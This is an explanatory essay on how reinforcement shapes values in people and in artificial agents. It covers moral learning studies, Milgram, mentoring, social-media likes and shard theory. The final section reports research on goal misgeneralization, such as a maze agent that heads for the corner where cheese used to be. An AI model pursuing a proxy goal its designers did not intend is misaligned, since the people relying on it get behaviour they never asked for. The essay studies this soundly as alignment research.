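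Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, measured something closer to a value. Their participants learned to choose between options that brought them money and options that spared another person shocks. A model that tracked expected money and expected shocks separately explained their choices better than one that stored a single combined value for each option. In simplified form:

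value of an option = w × expected money − (1 − w) × expected pain to the other person

The weight w differed a lot between people and predicted their choices in a separate task where helping was costly. Suppose a person gives money a weight w of 0.6 and pain a weight of 0.4, and an option has an expected money value of 1 and an expected pain value of 1. The option's value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the person prefers it to an option that brings neither money nor pain. If the experimenter announces that the money has run out, the value falls immediately to −0.4. A learner that had stored only the combined value of 0.2 would have to choose the option several more times before giving it up.

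This resembles the case of the rats that suddenly approached the salt lever, since what an option leads to is learned but its worth can be recalculated. To test whether reinforcement changes a moral value, researchers would therefore have to change w. They could measure w, reward some participants for helping over several weeks, and then measure w again in a new task where nobody gets paid.

### Can reward make people like effort?

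Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, ran a similar test with mental effort, which, according to many theories, people avoid whenever they can. In their first experiment, 121 participants did memory tasks of varying difficulty, and some received rewards based on how much effort they put in. The researchers measured effort from heart and blood vessel activity so they could reward effort itself instead of performance.

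Participants then chose how hard their mathematics problems would be. They knew they would no longer be rewarded for their performance, but those who had been rewarded for effort still chose harder problems. Later online experiments gave similar results, and Clay and colleagues concluded that people can learn to value effort.

The study passes the test of transfer, because mathematics differs from a memory task, and it partly passes the test of persistence. A participant who wanted only money had no reason to choose harder problems. Learning theorists explain the result by saying that effort becomes rewarding after repeatedly preceding a reward, much as the rats in Parkinson's experiment came to value a cue for sugar water. *The pleasure of effort* traces the idea to older experiments in which rats and children worked harder at a task if they had previously earned rewards for a hard task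 rather than an easy one.

Habit is another possible explanation. People who are rewarded for effort probably work harder during training, so they also get more practice at working hard. Researchers could separate the two explanations by getting another group to work just as hard without rewarding effort. If reward matters, that group should choose easier problems afterwards than the rewarded group does. Either way, choosing harder problems in one session doesn't show that someone has become a hard-working person.

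### When toys make toddlers less helpful

In 2008 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that rewarding young children for helping can make them help less later. Twenty-month-old children handed back objects that an adult could not reach. Some received a toy each time, some received praise, and others received nothing. When the rewards stopped, the children who had received toys helped less than either of the other groups.

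A simple learning rule wrongly predicts that toddlers rewarded for helping will never become less helpful than toddlers who weren't. Suppose helping is innately worth 0.5 to a toddler, a toy adds 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. After five acts of helping, the stored value of helping is 1.01 for a toddler who got toys and 0.34 for one who got nothing. Once the toys stop, the higher value falls towards 0.5 while the lower one rises towards it, so the rewarded toddler's value never drops below the other's.

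Disappointment over the missing toy may be unpleasant enough to push the value of helping below 0.5. This explanation works only if the children cared much less about praise than about toys, because the end of praise should also be disappointing, and the praised children went on helping.

An older experiment suggests that the reason for acting matters too. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised a certificate for drawing pictures to some preschool children who already liked drawing. These children later spent about half as much time drawing as children who had received no certificate. Other children got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and their interest did not fall. Reinforcement should have strengthened drawing in both groups that received a certificate.

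Psychologists have long disagreed about how common this undermining effect is. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments and concluded that expected tangible rewards tend to reduce interest in an activity. Judy Cameron and colleagues replied that this happens mainly with activities people already enjoy, and that rewards can increase interest in dull ones. That would reconcile Clay's findings with Warneken and Tomasello's, since Clay's adults may have had little liking for mental effort, while the toddlers helped readily from the start. It would also let researchers derive a much more precise prediction from a learning theory, provided they measured people's interest before offering any reward.

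Each theory of value formation can explain the toddlers' behaviour with an added assumption. The assumptions below are suggestions, and each leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false.

| Theory | Possible addition | What should then happen |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | The toys created a toy-seeking shard, which competes with helping in that situation | The same toddlers should help as much as ever in places that don't remind them of the toys |
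| Byrnes's account | Toys draw attention away from the adult's pleasure, which is the innate reward for helping | Toys should do less harm if the adult is also visibly delighted |
| Evolved modules | A mechanism treats payment as a sign of trade, in which help depends on a return | Even a worthless token should reduce helping if the adult offers it as payment |
| Cultural learning | Toddlers infer from payment that adults regard helping as a chore | A toy that appears by accident after helping should do no harm |

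If getting a toy made children help less only when an adult deliberately handed it to them, shard theory could still explain the result, because the adult is part of the situation. But its supporters would not have predicted this result from the toy's value alone. They would need to explain how a child's understanding of a reward changes what the child learns from it.

### Rewards as messages

Parents and teachers may not intend their rewards to work as reinforcement. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a boy whose parents give him sweets for using the toilet. He could learn that using the toilet gets him sweets, or he could infer from the sweets that his parents want him to use the toilet. Cushman is the same psychologist who explains moral judgment partly by reinforcement.

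To find out which kind of lesson people try to teach, the researchers asked them to train cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering a garden. In the first experiment, 39 people watched dogs make single moves and responded to each with anything from a mild shock to some treats.

Rewarding every correct step can ruin the training. Suppose the house is four steps away, each step towards it earns the dog 0.5, and stepping back carries no penalty. Going straight there earns 2, but stepping forwards and back earns 0.5 each time, so the dog has earned 2.5 after five rounds and can carry on indefinitely. A dog that cared only about treats would never go into the house. To reinforce the right behaviour, a trainer would save the reward for the end or punish turning back.

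Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that created at least one such loop. On average, their feedback would have rewarded a dog for walking through the garden and back to where it had started. Fifteen participants mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, while 16 rewarded dogs for being on the path, even when they were walking the wrong way. The loops were just as common when all the rewards were physical, such as biscuits, as when they were all verbal. Ho and colleagues also found that participants strongly tended to use rewards as messages when they trained a single dog over time and when they taught computer programs that learned from the feedback.

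Punishment may work similarly. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* reports that people expect a punishment that leaves the offender no worse off to be as effective as a harmful one, as long as it sends a message.

These experiments tested how people teach and did not test how children learn. A child might still exploit a badly designed reward, for example by emptying the toy box again to earn another sweet for tidying up. But if children usually understand what someone means to teach them with a reward, a list of the sweets and praise they received is a poor record of their reinforcement history, because the same sweet could teach one child to value tidiness and another to value sweets.

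A learning theorist can accommodate this by adding a model of other people's intentions and a reward for doing what they approve of. Byrnes's account can include both because it already has innate social drives. But a version of shard theory with only a few simple rewards would have to explain how approval became rewarding. An evolutionary psychologist can say that infants are born ready to be taught. Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, for example, think infants expect an adult who makes eye contact to tell them something of general use. However, *The cultural evolution of teaching* argues that the evidence for this view is unsound. For instance, infants notice eye contact but don't consistently prefer it to an averted gaze.

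### A year with a mentor

Most experiments on moral learning use adults, whose values have been developing for years and who may learn differently from children. Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher (2025), in *Moral Learning and Decision-Making Across the Lifespan*, report that model-based learning has less influence in childhood than in adulthood. To find out how values form, researchers also need to change children's experiences and follow the children for years.

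In a 2020 study, the economist Fabian Kosse and his colleagues randomly assigned some German primary-school children from disadvantaged families to a mentor for a year. The mentors, mostly university students, usually spent an afternoon a week with the child on activities such as cooking, playing or going on trips. The researchers measured prosociality by combining how much the children shared in games, how much they trusted other people, and how their mothers described their everyday behaviour towards others.

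The children with mentors became more prosocial than those without, and the difference was still there two years later. Before the mentoring, children from disadvantaged families were less prosocial on average than children from better-off ones, and the increase was large enough that such mentoring could close the gap. Because mentors were assigned at random, differences in genes or parenting are unlikely to explain the result. The result also shows that a change in a child's surroundings can affect values, even though twin studies find only small shared-environment effects.

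This is much better evidence of a lasting change than a single laboratory session, because the effect carried over from afternoons with a mentor to games and behaviour at home, and it persisted after the meetings ended. It is less clear that the children came to endorse different principles, because they could share and trust more without thinking they ought to.

We also can't tell from the study how the mentors changed the children. A mentor might have reinforced sharing with smiles or praise. The child might have watched the mentor being kind to a stranger and adopted the same aim, which Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning. Or the mentor might have explained why sharing is fair; Rigoli treats verbal instruction as a possible further way of acquiring ends. A year of reliable attention might also have made children more trusting without teaching them anything about generosity. All of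 these probably happened together. Random assignment separates the effect of having a mentor from the effect of the child's background, but it doesn't separate the effects of different parts of mentoring.

Kusev and colleagues cite a study of moral outrage on social media. When people could easily see how much outrage others expressed, those norms influenced them more than feedback on their own posts did. If the same is true of children and mentors, a mentor who behaves generously but rarely praises the child should have more effect than one who praises sharing but never shares. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning children to mentors trained in one style or the other.

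## Why are context-dependent values hard to predict, and what makes them testable?

The mentoring study compared groups of children, but predicting what one child will do is much harder if values depend on context. According to Pope and Turner, a value influences a decision most in situations like those where reward built it up. A girl whose mentor praised her for sharing while they cooked might share readily in a kitchen and hardly at all on a football pitch. To predict her choices, a researcher needs her reinforcement history, a measure of how closely the present situation resembles each past one, and some idea of why she thought she got each reward. This dependence on the past made Turner doubt that experiments could test the whole theory.

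### The same rewards, opposite choices

A small invented model shows the difficulty. A teacher takes a pupil aside and asks whether the pupil's friend copied in an exam. The pupil can tell the truth or cover for the friend, and chooses whichever has the higher value:

value of an action = sum of (past reward for it × similarity of that occasion to the present one)

Suppose three features of the situation matter: a teacher is asking, a friend could get into trouble, and nobody else is listening. A past occasion with all three has a similarity of 1. Each feature that differs multiplies the similarity by q, which is 0.5 to begin with. (In 1987 Roger Shepard argued that people and animals generalise in roughly this way, with the tendency falling exponentially as situations become less alike.)

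Lena and Omar have both had six rewards for telling the truth and four for covering for a friend, each worth 1.

| Child | Past occasions that brought reward | Features that differ | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | Owning up to a teacher in private, six times | 1 | Truth: 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 |
| Lena | Covering for a friend when a crowd of children asked, four times | 2 | Covering: 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 |
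| Omar | Owning up to a crowd of children, six times | 3 | Truth: 6 × 0.125 = 0.75 |
| Omar | Covering for a friend when a teacher asked in front of the class, four times | 1 | Covering: 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 |

Lena tells the truth and Omar covers for his friend, although a simple count of their rewards would show no difference between them.

Suppose Omar unexpectedly tells the truth. A theorist can raise q to 0.9, meaning that Omar generalises more widely. Telling the truth is then worth 6 × 0.729 = 4.4 to him and covering is worth 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so the model fits. If Lena covers for her friend, the theorist can keep q at 0.5 and decide that only the risk to a friend matters. Telling the truth is still worth 3.0 to her, but covering rises to 4.0, so the model fits again.

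The learner's beliefs make the model even more flexible. Turner notes that the effect of a reward depends on how the learner would answer a question such as "Why did I get the banana?" Lena may have attributed her teachers' praise mostly to their good mood and only one-fifth to her own honesty. Telling the truth would then be worth 0.6 to her, less than the 1.0 for covering.

A theorist who sets these numbers after seeing the choice can explain either choice by either child, so neither choice is evidence for the theory. Setting them beforehand makes the model testable. Researchers could ask other people how alike the situations are, estimate q from Omar's choices in a dozen other dilemmas, and then predict his choice in this one. If they estimated q at 0.5 and Omar told the truth, the model would have failed.

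### Explaining Milgram

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning at Yale. An experimenter instructed each volunteer, the "teacher", to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was usually an actor. In the best-known version, 65% of the teachers continued to 450 volts. Across Milgram's variations, this share ranged from 0% to 92.5%, according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a review from a network that promotes reproducible research.

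*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% gave the maximum shock. It coded each condition on 14 properties and found that eight of them affected obedience. Three were how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was. The others were how far the experimenter was from the teacher, how close the learner was to the teacher physically and personally, how directly the teacher delivered the shock, and whether other people pressed the teacher to stop.

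Pope and Turner explain Milgram's results by childhood rewards. Most people have often gained approval by obeying parents and teachers, so an authority figure activates the shards that favour obedience. Other shards, such as concern for a person in pain, oppose them. This explanation fits the variations of the experiment well. An experimenter who gives orders from another room resembles a schoolteacher less than one standing at the desk, and a learner in the same room activates concern more strongly than one behind a wall.

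The explanation fits another variation just as easily. The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram’s shocking obedience experiments* describes a little-known condition in which the learner was a friend or relative of the teacher. Only 15% of these teachers gave every shock. *The secret shock study* quotes a man who told the experimenter that he couldn't go on because his friend was in pain, but then read the next question and gave the next shock. A shard theorist would say that friendship and obedience competed in these teachers and that friendship usually won. But if 90% of them had shocked their friends, the same theorist could have said that friends learn to obey their schoolteacher together, or that people expect a friend to forgive them.

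Group pressure reduced obedience in Milgram's own experiments. FORRT reports that in a later partial replication, participants who saw another person refuse to continue obeyed as often as those who saw nobody refuse. Shard theory can explain the difference by saying that one refusal resembles too few of the occasions when people gained approval by following their friends, but it could have explained a large effect of one refusal equally well.

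The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* summarizes the objection that a general tendency to obey can't explain why so many participants refused. On this rival view, people continue when they identify with the experimenter and his scientific aims, and stop when they identify with the learner. In 2012 Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith asked social psychologists and non-experts to read descriptions of the variations of Milgram's experiment and judge whether each would lead people to identify with the experimenter or the learner. Their ratings matched the actual differences in obedience fairly well.

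Shard theorists could have made a prediction in much the same way. People who don't know the results could rate how closely each variation resembles times when children gain approval by obeying. The theorists would then predict, for each of ten pairs of variations, which one produced more obedience. Someone guessing at random would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts.

Common sense might also do well at predicting how obedience varies with the situation, since most people would expect a man to be less willing to shock his friend than a stranger. But it predicts the overall level of obedience badly. Psychiatrists Milgram consulted expected about one person in a thousand to give the maximum shock. Shard theory doesn't predict the overall level either, at least not without a lot of information about how people grew up.

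A prediction about people with different histories would test the theory better. If people obey in the laboratory because they won approval for obeying at school, adults whose teachers rewarded them for arguing should stop obeying earlier than other adults. The difference should shrink when the experimenter looks and behaves less like a teacher. People might guess the first effect from common sense, but they would be unlikely to guess the second.

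### Evolved strategies that depend on conditions

Evolutionary psychologists have the same difficulty when they propose a conditional strategy, an evolved mechanism that produces different behaviour under different conditions. If a theorist says that men evolved to be jealous, and husbands in some society don't much mind their wives' affairs, the theorist can explain the exception by naming whichever condition sets that society apart. With enough conditions added this way, the theory can fit every society on record without predicting how people in a new one will behave.

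But a theory can specify the condition before anyone looks at the data. In 2020, the anthropologist Brooke Scelza and her colleagues published a test that did this, based on Trivers's theory of parental investment. Where fathers do a lot for their children, a man whose wife has an affair risks doing more for another man's child, and a woman whose husband has an affair risks losing more help. People should therefore condemn infidelity more severely in societies where fathers invest more. The researchers also expected milder judgments where extramarital sex is common and where women outnumber men.

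Researchers surveyed 1,048 people in 11 populations, eight of them small-scale societies such as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia. Participants rated how bad it is for a man or a woman in their society to have sex or become emotionally involved with someone other than their partner. Anthropologists who had worked with each population for years scored how much time fathers spent with their children and how much they provided for them.

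The estimates below show how ratings of sexual infidelity changed with these scores. Negative numbers mean harsher ratings, and the brackets hold 89% intervals.

| What fathers contribute | Effect on ratings of unfaithful men | Effect on ratings of unfaithful women |
|---|---|---|
| Direct care | −0.62 (−1.15 to −0.11) | −0.46 (−1.11 to 0.20) |
| Provisioning | −0.69 (−1.24 to −0.16) | −0.30 (−0.94 to 0.34) |

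All four estimates have the predicted sign, but only those for unfaithful men are clearly different from zero. The argument about raising another man's child applies to unfaithful women, so the evidence is weakest for the best-known part of the theory. As predicted, people judged infidelity less harshly where it was more common. The ratio of women to men had no meaningful effect on the ratings.

Another result went against the standard evolutionary account, which says that women mind emotional infidelity more because it threatens their husband's support. Asked to choose which kind was more upsetting, most women chose emotional infidelity in only four of the 11 populations, including Los Angeles and Okinawa. Scelza and her colleagues suggest that sexual infidelity is a better sign of lost support in some places. Several Tsimane women said that a man who slept with someone else would stop caring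 for his children, who would then fall ill, but that a purely emotional attachment would not do this. This is another condition added after the result, but it could become a prediction if researchers asked women in a new population which kind of affair harms a family more before asking which upsets them more.

The main hypothesis predicted the direction of an effect in advance, although an earlier study of the Himba in Namibia, one of the 11 populations, had already suggested that jealousy varies with local conditions. The hypothesis did not predict how severe the ratings would be in any particular place. To predict that, the researchers would have to apply the model they fitted to these populations to a twelfth.

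Even a successful prediction wouldn't show that the strategy evolved. Participants rated how bad infidelity is, which measures a social norm at least as much as a private feeling, and their population predicted their ratings better than their sex did. Children could learn harsher norms in societies where a father's departure does more damage, so cultural learning would predict much the same pattern as an evolved conditional strategy.

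### Stable patterns at a summer camp

To predict how individuals will behave, researchers first have to know whether each person's behaviour varies between situations in a stable way. In the 1920s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb collected daily records of boys at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals and how much he played alone. The average correlation between behaviour in different situations was only about 0.14. Many later studies found similarly low figures, and psychologists began to ask whether people had consistent personalities.

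In 1994 Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright reported a different way of looking for consistency. Over six weeks at a children's summer camp, observers recorded what each child did for at least about 150 hours. They covered five kinds of situation, including when another child teased him, when another child approached him in a friendly way, and when an adult warned him. The researchers compared each child's behavior with what the other children usually did in the same situation.

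Two boys might be equally aggressive on average, but one might shout mainly when adults warned him and the other when children tried to be friendly. Shoda and his colleagues called such a pattern an if-then profile. They divided the observations of each child into two sets and found that the child's profile in one set tended to resemble the profile in the other, especially for verbal aggression. Psychologists usually averaged over situations, which would have hidden the difference between the two boys.

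Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, explain the profiles by the thoughts and feelings that a situation activates. In their theory, people differ in how readily particular beliefs, expectations, feelings and goals come to mind, and in how these connect to each other and to features of situations. A boy who expects friendly children to make fun of him will react to an invitation as other boys react to an insult. The theory is close to Pope and Turner's picture of shards that situations activate, but it doesn't require that reward formed the connections.

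Researchers can use a profile of a boy's behaviour in July to predict how he will respond to an adult's warning in August, without knowing anything about his childhood. To predict how he will respond to a kind of situation they have never seen him in, such as his first job interview, they also need a measure of how similar it is to situations they have seen him in. The camp data give some support for using such a measure, because children behaved more consistently across situations that shared psychological features, such as involving an adult or being unpleasant.

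A profile's stability does not show where the profile came from. Inherited temperament, an evolved response to threats and a history of reward could each explain why the boy shouts at adults. To test the learning explanation, researchers would have to change what happens after a warning and see whether his profile changes more in that situation and similar ones than in others.

### A reward's value depends on the alternatives

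Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unknown histories because the experimenter controls every reward. But they have also shown that a list of rewards isn't enough to predict what people will value. In experiments that Stefano Palminteri and Maël Lebreton reviewed in 2021, people seemed to learn the value of an outcome relative to what else they could have got.

In a typical experiment, participants learn about two pairs of options. In the rich pair, one option has a 75% chance of paying 10 points and the other a 25% chance. In the poor pair, the chances are the same but the prize is 1 point. Participants then choose between the worse option from the rich pair and the better option from the poor pair, which they have never seen together.

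The worse rich option pays 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points on average, and the better poor option pays 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. A learner that stored the average number of points would choose the rich one. Suppose instead that the brain rescales each outcome to the range available at the time:

relative reward = (outcome − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

A prize then counts as 1 in either pair and no prize counts as 0. The learner values the worse rich option at 0.25 and the better poor option at 0.75, so it makes a mistake that people often make and prefers the poor one, which pays less than a third as much.

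Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins proposed another explanation in 2023. People may set themselves the goal of finding the better option in each pair and feel rewarded when they reach it, whatever the prize. In their model, learning depends on a mixture of the points and this internal reward. Across seven studies, including a new preregistered experiment, the model explained people's choices at least as well as rescaling did.

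These experiments come closer to a proper test of prediction than most work on values, because a researcher can fit a model to the learning phase alone and then use it to predict choices between options that participants have never had to compare. The simple model with stored averages fails to predict the mistake participants make, while both of its rivals can predict it. However, the new choices are still very similar to the old ones, since they involve the same pictures and points and are made on the same afternoon.

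If moral learning works similarly, the numbers for Lena and Omar were too simple. A word of praise might count as 1 in a home where praise is rare and as 0.2 in one where parents praise everything. The researcher would need a record of what the child usually received as well as what she received for being honest. Under Molinaro and Collins's explanation, the researcher would also need to know what the child was trying to achieve.

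### Histories recorded by social media

Social media companies record what each user posted, when, and how many likes each post received. If likes are rewarding, this is a reinforcement history for one small part of a person's behaviour, a kind of record that is missing for most of life.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. They adapted a model of how fast a rat presses a lever. Posting takes effort, which is a reason to wait, but waiting means missing out on likes, and people who usually get many likes miss out on more. The model compares each post's likes with a reference level based on that effort and those missed likes, and uses the difference to adjust the time until the next post. It therefore predicts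 that people will post sooner when they have recently received many likes.

On Instagram, users waited about 18% less between posts when the model's estimate of their reward rate was high than when it was low, a difference of about eight hours. On the forums, the reduction was 8% to 18%. For about 70% of Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model with a constant tendency to post. But a group of users hardly seemed to respond to likes.

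In data like these, something else could cause both the likes and the posts. For example, a gardener might post more in June because there are more flowers to show, and get more likes because more people want to see them. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they liked for 25 minutes, and changed the number of likes halfway through. Participants took 10.9% longer between posts when each post received 0 to 9 likes than when it received 10 to 19.

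This is good evidence that likes affect how often people post, but weaker evidence that the model can predict behaviour in new situations, because the researchers compared the models on the same posts they had used to fit them, with a standard penalty for extra parameters. They could instead have fitted the model to a person's first hundred posts and predicted the next hundred, or used a person's behaviour on Instagram to predict their behaviour on a forum. The model's success in four separate sets of users does show that the general pattern isn't limited to Instagram.

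Users with many followers seemed to get less out of each like, which suggests that they had become used to getting likes. Age may matter too. *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024) applied a reinforcement learning model to more than 1.6 million Instagram posts by 16,613 people and reported that adolescents were more sensitive to likes than adults. So the same record of likes could lead to different behaviour in an adolescent and an adult.

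Expressing outrage has more to do with morality than the timing of posts does. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a computer program to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's likes and shares for outrage doubled on one day, that user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. Someone who usually posted ten outraged tweets a day would be expected to post 10.2 or 10.3. This effect could add up across millions of people, but it is far too small to predict what one person will write tomorrow.

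Brady and colleagues specified their main analysis in advance and ran it on two groups. One had tweeted about the disputed appointment of Brett Kavanaugh to the US Supreme Court, and the other about an airline that dragged a passenger off a plane. The main effect appeared in both groups, although the second was less politically engaged. Both groups also expressed more outrage after getting more likes than usual. Reinforcement learning also predicts less outrage after fewer likes than usual, but only the first group showed this.

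Likes had less effect on people whose networks were politically extreme, perhaps because their feeds already showed them that outrage was normal. In two experiments with 240 participants in total, people who had just scrolled through mostly outraged tweets were much more likely to choose an outraged tweet for their first post, before anyone had rewarded them for it. A reinforcement history that included only the likes a person had received would not account for this effect.

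Participants in the experiments were told to get as many likes as they could, so choosing outraged tweets may have been only a tactic. The analysis of real users has a similar limit, because it measured what people wrote, not what they felt. As with the boy whose father paid him to read, researchers would have to look for the change where it brings no reward, perhaps in how people vote or what they give to charity.

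Repetition may explain part of the pattern, as it did in Collins's experiments. Other researchers fitted a model to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users and found a mixture of reinforcement learning and habit, with more signs of habit in people who posted more often. Researchers could separate the two after a platform changes its ranking system and some users suddenly get far fewer likes. A model fitted to those users' earlier posts should predict who cuts back quickly and who keeps posting much as before.

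## What can artificial agents with a known history show?

Researchers can keep a full record of what an artificial agent was rewarded for, which nobody has for a person. In 2023, Turner and colleagues therefore tested ideas from shard theory on a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections change during training. They knew exactly what the network had been rewarded for, and they could put it in thousands of new situations and change its internal activity to see what happened.

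### A mouse that learned to find cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, studies agents that competently pursue something their designers did not intend. One of its agents is a network trained to steer a cartoon mouse through mazes. The mouse started at the bottom left of each maze, and the only reward was 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ended the episode. During training the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, and by the end the mouse reached it almost every time.

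With this history, going to the cheese and going to the top right corner bring the same reward. The two lead to different places only when the cheese is somewhere else. In those mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and occasionally to neither.

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner (2023) asked readers to predict the results before publishing any. The team had already finished its first experiments, and its members had recorded their own predictions along the way. Turner asked readers, for example, how likely each of several distances was to affect the mouse's choice. One reader, who had talked to the team a little, guessed that the mouse would head for the top right but turn aside for cheese within about five squares. He also expected straight-line distance to matter, but not the number of steps.

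Turner also expected straight-line distance to matter, even among mazes with the same number of steps. According to the team's first report of its results, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, testing this was the only behavioural experiment he had proposed before the project began. The team also expected the mouse to choose cheese more often when it faced the choice near the corner. Their first analysis suggested the opposite, but they later attributed that result to a statistical artefact.

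### Shards or a utility function?

Peli Grietzer then did a more careful analysis with Turner's help. He ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The later paper *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) adds that the team also dropped mazes with cheese in the old 5 × 5 region. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of the 5,239 mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A standard statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The table shows how much worse the model did without each distance.

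| Distances in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was fewer steps away, closer in the picture, or nearer the corner. Shard theory explains this by the mouse's training, in which its rewarded moves towards cheese usually happened when all three distances were short. A new situation that resembles those occasions in any of these ways should activate the cheese shard more strongly.

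A simple utility model gives the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounts each by the number of steps needed to reach it. Suppose the cheese is worth 10 and each step takes 5% off. Cheese 10 steps away is then worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰ = 6.0, whether the path is a straight corridor or doubles back round a wall and ends only 2 squares from the start. The agent should therefore choose the same way in both mazes. If straight-line distance still affects its choice, that counts against this model. A limited view can't explain the effect, because the network receives the whole maze as input.

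Grietzer himself suggested a more complex utility model that might still be viable. Suppose the mouse gains a little value on every turn it spends near the corner and a fixed amount for the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. It would then gain more by fetching cheese near the corner, because the trip would hardly take it away from there. This would explain two of the three effects. Grietzer doubted that such models would predict the details well, but thought they deserved a fair test.

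The effect it leaves unexplained, that of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, is also the least certain of the three. That distance correlates at 0.89 with the number of steps to the cheese, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Grietzer repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. He and Turner described their statistics as not fully rigorous and had only weak confidence in this effect.

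Langosco and colleagues had also trained networks with the cheese placed in larger and smaller regions, and Mini and colleagues examined 13 of these networks, including the original. In all 13, the mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was fewer steps away and when it was closer to the corner. Straight-line distance to the cheese had the expected effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The mouse's behaviour is therefore good evidence against the simplest utility model, but it doesn't rule out utility models in general.

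### Looking inside the network

About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, or groups of units, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced that activity with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 values in that layer often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, though this worked poorly far from the usual route to the corner.

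These interventions show that the channels help cause cheese-seeking, which the correlations alone could not show. But they don't favour shards over a utility function, because an agent that maximises utility would also change course if someone altered its information about where the cheese was.

A later probing study of the same network put cheese in mazes with no inner walls. A simple classifier could detect from the activity in nearly every layer whether cheese was present, even when the mouse was far away. But the cheese noticeably changed the mouse's movements only when the mouse was close. This is what Pope and Turner mean by a value that the situation activates, since the network had information about distant cheese but that information had little influence. However, a discounting agent would also respond less to distant cheese, and without walls the number of steps to the cheese is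 too similar to the straight-line distance to tell the two explanations apart.

### Would a better agent simply want the cheese?

One commenter on Grietzer's analysis thought the mouse's mixed behaviour was a sign of a weak agent. He offered even odds that DreamerV3, a more advanced system that learns a model of its world, would reach the cheese in over 90% of test mazes after the same training. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that and very surprised by more than 99%. Turner didn't think the network was weak, because it had mastered its training mazes and so had a network with a quarter as many channels per layer.

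The commenter also predicted that a slight change to the training, such as putting cheese in two corners, would produce a pure cheese-finder. That outcome would be only weak evidence against shard theory, because on either view a mouse rewarded for finding cheese all over the maze should learn to seek it there. The DreamerV3 prediction is the better test because it keeps the history the same and changes only the learner.

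In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in similar mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the agents kept favouring the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. This makes sense because an agent that ignores the cheese still gets its reward in 99% of mazes if the cheese is elsewhere in only 1%.

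They also tried methods that train the agent more on mazes where its score is furthest below the best possible. These agents learned to go to the cheese even when it was away from the corner in only 1% of the original mazes. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training also worked when the two were separated in 1% of mazes. So the commenter was right that different training can remove the attraction to the corner, but a small change in where the cheese appears may not be enough.

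### The same rewards and different preferences

Even a complete record of an agent's rewards may not be enough to predict what it will pursue. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes with a black background. When the agents could choose between a red line and a green line instead, some preferred red, about as many preferred green, and many had no strong preference.

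The agents differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the network's starting connections and the mazes it trains on. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, which reach the network as separate channels. An agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel, and training favoured neither. Which channel an agent used mattered only when red and green appeared separately.

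Ramanauskas and Şimşek loosely compare the starting connections to genes and the mazes to a person's environment. All these agents would have the same list of rewards, since each was rewarded only for reaching yellow lines. To predict their preferences, a researcher would also need to know which feature of the line each agent had learned to use, which is another case of the credit assignment problem.

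### Predicting what an agent will pursue

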